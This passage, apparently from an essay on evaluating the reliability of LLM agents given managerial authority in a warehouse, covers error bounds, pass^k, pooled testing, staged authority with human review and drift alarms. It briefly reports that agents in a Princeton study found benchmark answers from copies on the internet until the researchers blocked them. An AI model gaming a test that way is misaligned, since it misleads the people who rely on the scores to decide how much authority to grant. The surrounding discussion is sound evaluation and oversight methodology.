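The program therefore has an even chance of lasting that long again. By the same reasoning, the warehouse has about an even chance of another faultless year after its faultless year of 104 warnings. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and then claims a typical time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed the claim before the test.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly gather, so a claim should always state how much confidence the evidence supports. They added that cheaper computing makes very long tests possible, and that the main doubt is then whether the test itself is trustworthy. The same doubt applies to LLMs. The warehouse could test its model on 3,000 invented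 warnings in a day, but how far it could trust the result would depend on whether the invented cases resemble real ones.

### Cases like those at work

Two weeks of orders in May can provide the 300 trials, but they don't include the Christmas rush. Suppose a tenth of the year's orders fall in December, and the model gets 10% of those wrong but only 0.5% of the others. Its error rate for the year is 1.45%, almost three times the rate expected in a May test. The orders in a short test also share suppliers, so one wrong delivery time can cause errors in many of them, and 300 orders may amount to far fewer independent trials.

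Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. They knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A model that does well in a vendor's demonstration warehouse still has to be tested with the suppliers, records and staff of the warehouse that will use it.

The people who run the test must also be able to recognize errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline cases in a well-known test because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Their research problems could instead make agents look too reliable. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could find the correct answers in several ways, including from copies on the internet, until the researchers blocked them. A company that tests a model on old case files faces a similar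 risk. If someone corrected a supplier's delivery time after an order arrived late, the model will see the corrected time and avoid a mistake it would have made when the order was placed.

### A test that outlasts the model

The warehouse can't collect 150 weeks of warnings from one model if it keeps up with new releases. The 15 models in the Princeton study, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, all came out within about two years (104 weeks). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models within months of the researchers' first cut-off in January 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 before the researchers had tested it. Andon changed the model in its San Francisco shop at least twice in about five months.

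A company could keep an old model for three years, most easily if it can download the model's weights and run them on its own computers. But it would have to go without better models, and its suppliers, staff and handbook would still change.

The company's own changes also weaken the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failure can show that it hasn't. An employer who rewrites the model's instructions every Monday never has more than 150 orders and two warnings as direct evidence about any version. It is better to make several corrections at once and test the new version on old cases.

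### Evidence from a hundred warehouses

If 100 warehouses used the same model and pooled their results, they would collect 200 warnings a week, reaching 300 in a week and a half and 3,000 in 15 weeks, well before the model was out of date. Many copies can therefore produce evidence that would take one copy too long. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year.

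Copies of one model share blind spots, but these do less damage to a pooled test of the copies' decisions than to a vote among them. People judge the decisions in a pooled test, whereas voting copies don't notice an error they share. If the model always counts jury duty as an unexcused absence, a test across 100 warehouses will reveal this much sooner than a test in one. The error should be counted because the claim of reliability is about that model.

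Evidence is weaker when copies of the model fail at the same time. When a snowstorm makes packers late across a region, the model may treat the storm as an excuse everywhere or nowhere, so 100 warnings provide little more evidence than one. The formula for correlated votes gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the correlation among a week's 200 warnings is only 0.1, they are worth about 10 independent ones, since 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 9.6. The warehouses would then need about 31 weeks to collect the equivalent of 300 independent warnings, which is still far less than 150 weeks.

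Simultaneous failures also concentrate the harm, since dozens of packers can receive the same wrongful warning in one week. A large outage on January 15, 1990, also interrupted the Bell switches' record.

Error rates can also differ between warehouses. Suppose the model never errs in 95 of them, but in the other five a faulty time clock makes half of the warnings wrong. The pooled error rate is 2.5%, though none of the hundred warehouses has that rate. Pooled results should therefore include each warehouse's own rate, and anyone adding a warehouse later has to check that its clock, handbook and shifts resemble those of the others.

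Someone must also judge the warnings, because an unexamined warning doesn't count as a trial. At half an hour each, 300 warnings take 150 hours, which is little time for 100 warehouses but a lot for a single warehouse with thirty people.

### Running the same case several times

If a company has only thirty old warnings and runs each one ten times, the 300 results are still evidence about thirty cases, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the 300. Repeated runs measure whether the model treats the same case the same way each time.

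Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used score for this, called pass^k. Their test has an agent serve simulated customers of an online shop or an airline, and an attempt succeeds only if the agent gives the customer the required information and leaves the database exactly as it should be. Pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts:

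C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts has a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a manager usually decides a leave request once.

OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2% (0.61^8). GPT-4o must therefore have done some tasks correctly nearly every time and others only occasionally.

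Agents are much better now, but the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time remains. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks in software products. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the best of the 11 models, succeeded in 74% of single attempts. Given three attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 88% of the tasks and all three times on 59%. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 83% and all three times on 58%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. Kimi K3's ratio on *E-Bench* is 0.80, so after one success on a randomly chosen task, the chance that the next two attempts also succeed is about 80%.

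High consistency can also mean that an agent fails every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, the agent should go ahead in some cases, stop in others and divert in the rest. Eleven of 13 agents solved no "divert" case in all three attempts, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so for 11% of them. The failures recurred across attempts, so running these cases again would not have helped. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on the "stop" cases because it solved each one either three times or not at all.

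### The Princeton measures

Repeated runs test only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divide reliability into four dimensions with a total of twelve measures, a division they borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the researchers measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and use similar resources | Results still vary from run to run |
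| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with failures and new formats, but many are sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them | Calibration has improved; discrimination has improved on only one of the two tests |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breaches are | Newer models break fewer rules |

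Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes it harder to audit how they reached a decision. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On Princeton's leaderboard, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while their overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent was 75% accurate, so a company that chose by accuracy alone would have picked a different one.

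The numbers depend on how the researchers define the measures. Their first formula for consistency scored a task zero unless every run had the same result, and they corrected it after readers noticed the mistake. They also weight consistency, predictability and robustness equally, although a warehouse might care about one far more than another.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate for unpredictable errors not to matter. They doubt that agents based on LLMs are on course to reach this. By the rule of three, showing such accuracy takes 3,000 to 300,000 trials without an error. The warehouse would need 20 weeks to 38 years to collect that many trials from its stock orders, and 29 to almost 2,900 years from its warnings.

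In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or under what conditions it will work. They are right about general-purpose agents, but a company can settle all three for a narrow class of managerial decisions. In the warehouse example, the company can define a wrong reorder and knows its products and suppliers, so it can make a classical reliability claim about reorders, even if it can't make one about management in general.

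### Four stages of authority

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. The warehouse can do this in four stages, giving the model more authority only as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | What it can show | What moves the model up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Errors on many cases, and whether answers change between runs | An upper bound on errors below the limit | Too many errors, or answers that vary |
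| Shadow test | Errors on live records, with their gaps and late entries | An upper bound below the limit, including a busy period | Results much worse than in the replay |
| Action after approval | Effects on suppliers and staff, and how often the reviewer objects | Few objections, after allowing for errors the reviewer misses | A costly error, or too many objections |
| Action alone, with sampling | Accuracy over months, and any change in it | Nothing, unless the company raises the limits | An alarm, or a new model, instruction or tool |

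The replay is quick and cheap. A year's 7,800 stock orders are enough to examine each season and supplier separately, provided each file contains only the information available on the day of the order. But the warehouse has results only for the orders its buyer placed, so someone will have to judge some of the differences between her orders and the model's. The replay also doesn't show whether the model can use the live ordering system.

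In a shadow test, the model works with today's records, which may be missing a delivery that nobody has entered yet. However, nobody carries out the model's decisions, so the test doesn't show how it would handle their consequences. If it would have ordered 80 rolls of tape and the buyer orders 40, the next day's stock reflects the buyer's order. Staff don't react to the model's decisions either, so the test can't show which excuses they would learn to use with it.

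Once the model can act with a reviewer's approval, its orders go to suppliers and its rotas go to packers. The reviewer's objections then give a measure of its accuracy, but they understate its errors because the reviewer misses some. If Ruth rightly objects to 3 of 300 decisions and catches 41% of errors, as the managers in the org-chart experiment did, the model probably made about seven errors. Planting known errors among the decisions she reviews can give an estimate of her own catch rate.

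The model may act alone only on decisions that someone can check afterwards. For stock orders, ordinary code can count every empty shelf. A person needs to check only a few random orders for problems that don't show up in the stock figures, such as a misleading email to a supplier.

Stock orders could pass through the first three stages in about three months. Warnings stay at the approval stage indefinitely, which is reasonable, since gathering the evidence for the next stage would take years. Littlewood and Strigini recommend arranging the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on nearly perfect software, and cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that never credited safety software with fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands.

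### Noticing a change

Even after a model has qualified to make decisions, it can become less accurate without being changed, for example when a supplier becomes slower. The warehouse therefore needs an alarm that is sensitive enough to detect real changes but not so sensitive that it goes off every month.

Suppose the model normally gets 1% of the 150 weekly orders wrong. It will make one or two errors in a typical week, and six or more in only 0.4% of weeks, or about once in four and a half years. If the error rate rises to 5%, it will make six or more errors in about 77% of weeks. An alarm set at six errors therefore catches a fall to 95% accuracy within a week or two of the results arriving, with few false alarms. If one supplier accounts for all six errors, the company can take back that supplier's orders and leave the rest to the model.

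Such an alarm doesn't work for warnings. At a 2% error rate, the model already issues about two wrongful warnings a year, so the first one wouldn't show that the rate had risen. Even at 10%, it would issue only one every five weeks on average. The warehouse has to monitor the inputs instead, by comparing the time clock with the parcel scans each month.

The company can also run the same 100 past cases through the model every month, several times each. If the answers change when the company has changed nothing, the provider may have altered the model. The company can use the same cases to compare models before switching. A new model that gets 98 of them right looks better than an old one that gets 97 right, but it may have fixed the old model's three errors and introduced two new ones. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k hides such changes because it averages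 over tasks, and compares repeated runs task by task instead. A case that goes from five right answers out of five to none has clearly worsened, while a drop from five to four may be chance. The company should look at each new error before switching, since two late tape orders matter less than one wrongful warning.

### A written claim for orders and for warnings

The four parts of a reliability claim (the class of decision, the working conditions, the error limit and the evidence) fit on one page, together with the events that end the claim. For the warehouse, the page might look like this:

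| | Stock orders | Written warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Class of decision | Reorders of the 400 regular products | Warnings for lateness |
| Level of authority | Acts alone, up to $2,000 an order and $50,000 a week | Drafts only; Ruth decides after talking to the employee |
| Working conditions | Present suppliers, outside December | Present handbook; time clock checked monthly |
| What counts as an error | An empty shelf, or more than four weeks' supply | A breach of the handbook, a false record or an ignored excuse |
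| Error limit | 2% of orders | 10% of drafts |
| Evidence | Shadow test: 11 of 1,050 orders wrong | Replay: 2 of 104 past cases wrong |
| 95% upper bound | 1.7% | 6% |
| Judge | Head buyer, using stock records | Two managers from another company |
| Cases passed to a person | 5% | All |
| Not covered | First orders of new products | Warnings the model should have proposed but didn't |
| The claim ends with | A new model, instruction, tool or supplier; six errors in a week; twelve months | A new model, instruction, tool or handbook; a wrongful warning that reaches an employee; six months |

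The model made two errors in 104 warning cases. This observed rate of 1.9% is just under the 2% limit for orders, but the result is also compatible with a true rate of 6%, or about six wrongful drafts a year. To support a 2% limit after two errors, the warehouse would need about 315 cases, which would take three years. It claims a limit of 10% for warnings because its results support that figure and because Ruth talks to the employee before anything takes effect.

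The warehouse can promise that no order will exceed $2,000 only because the ordering software rejects larger ones. The shadow test alone would not be enough. Even if none of its 1,050 orders exceeded $2,000, by the rule of three up to 0.3% of future orders could still do so, or about 22 in a year of 7,800 orders.
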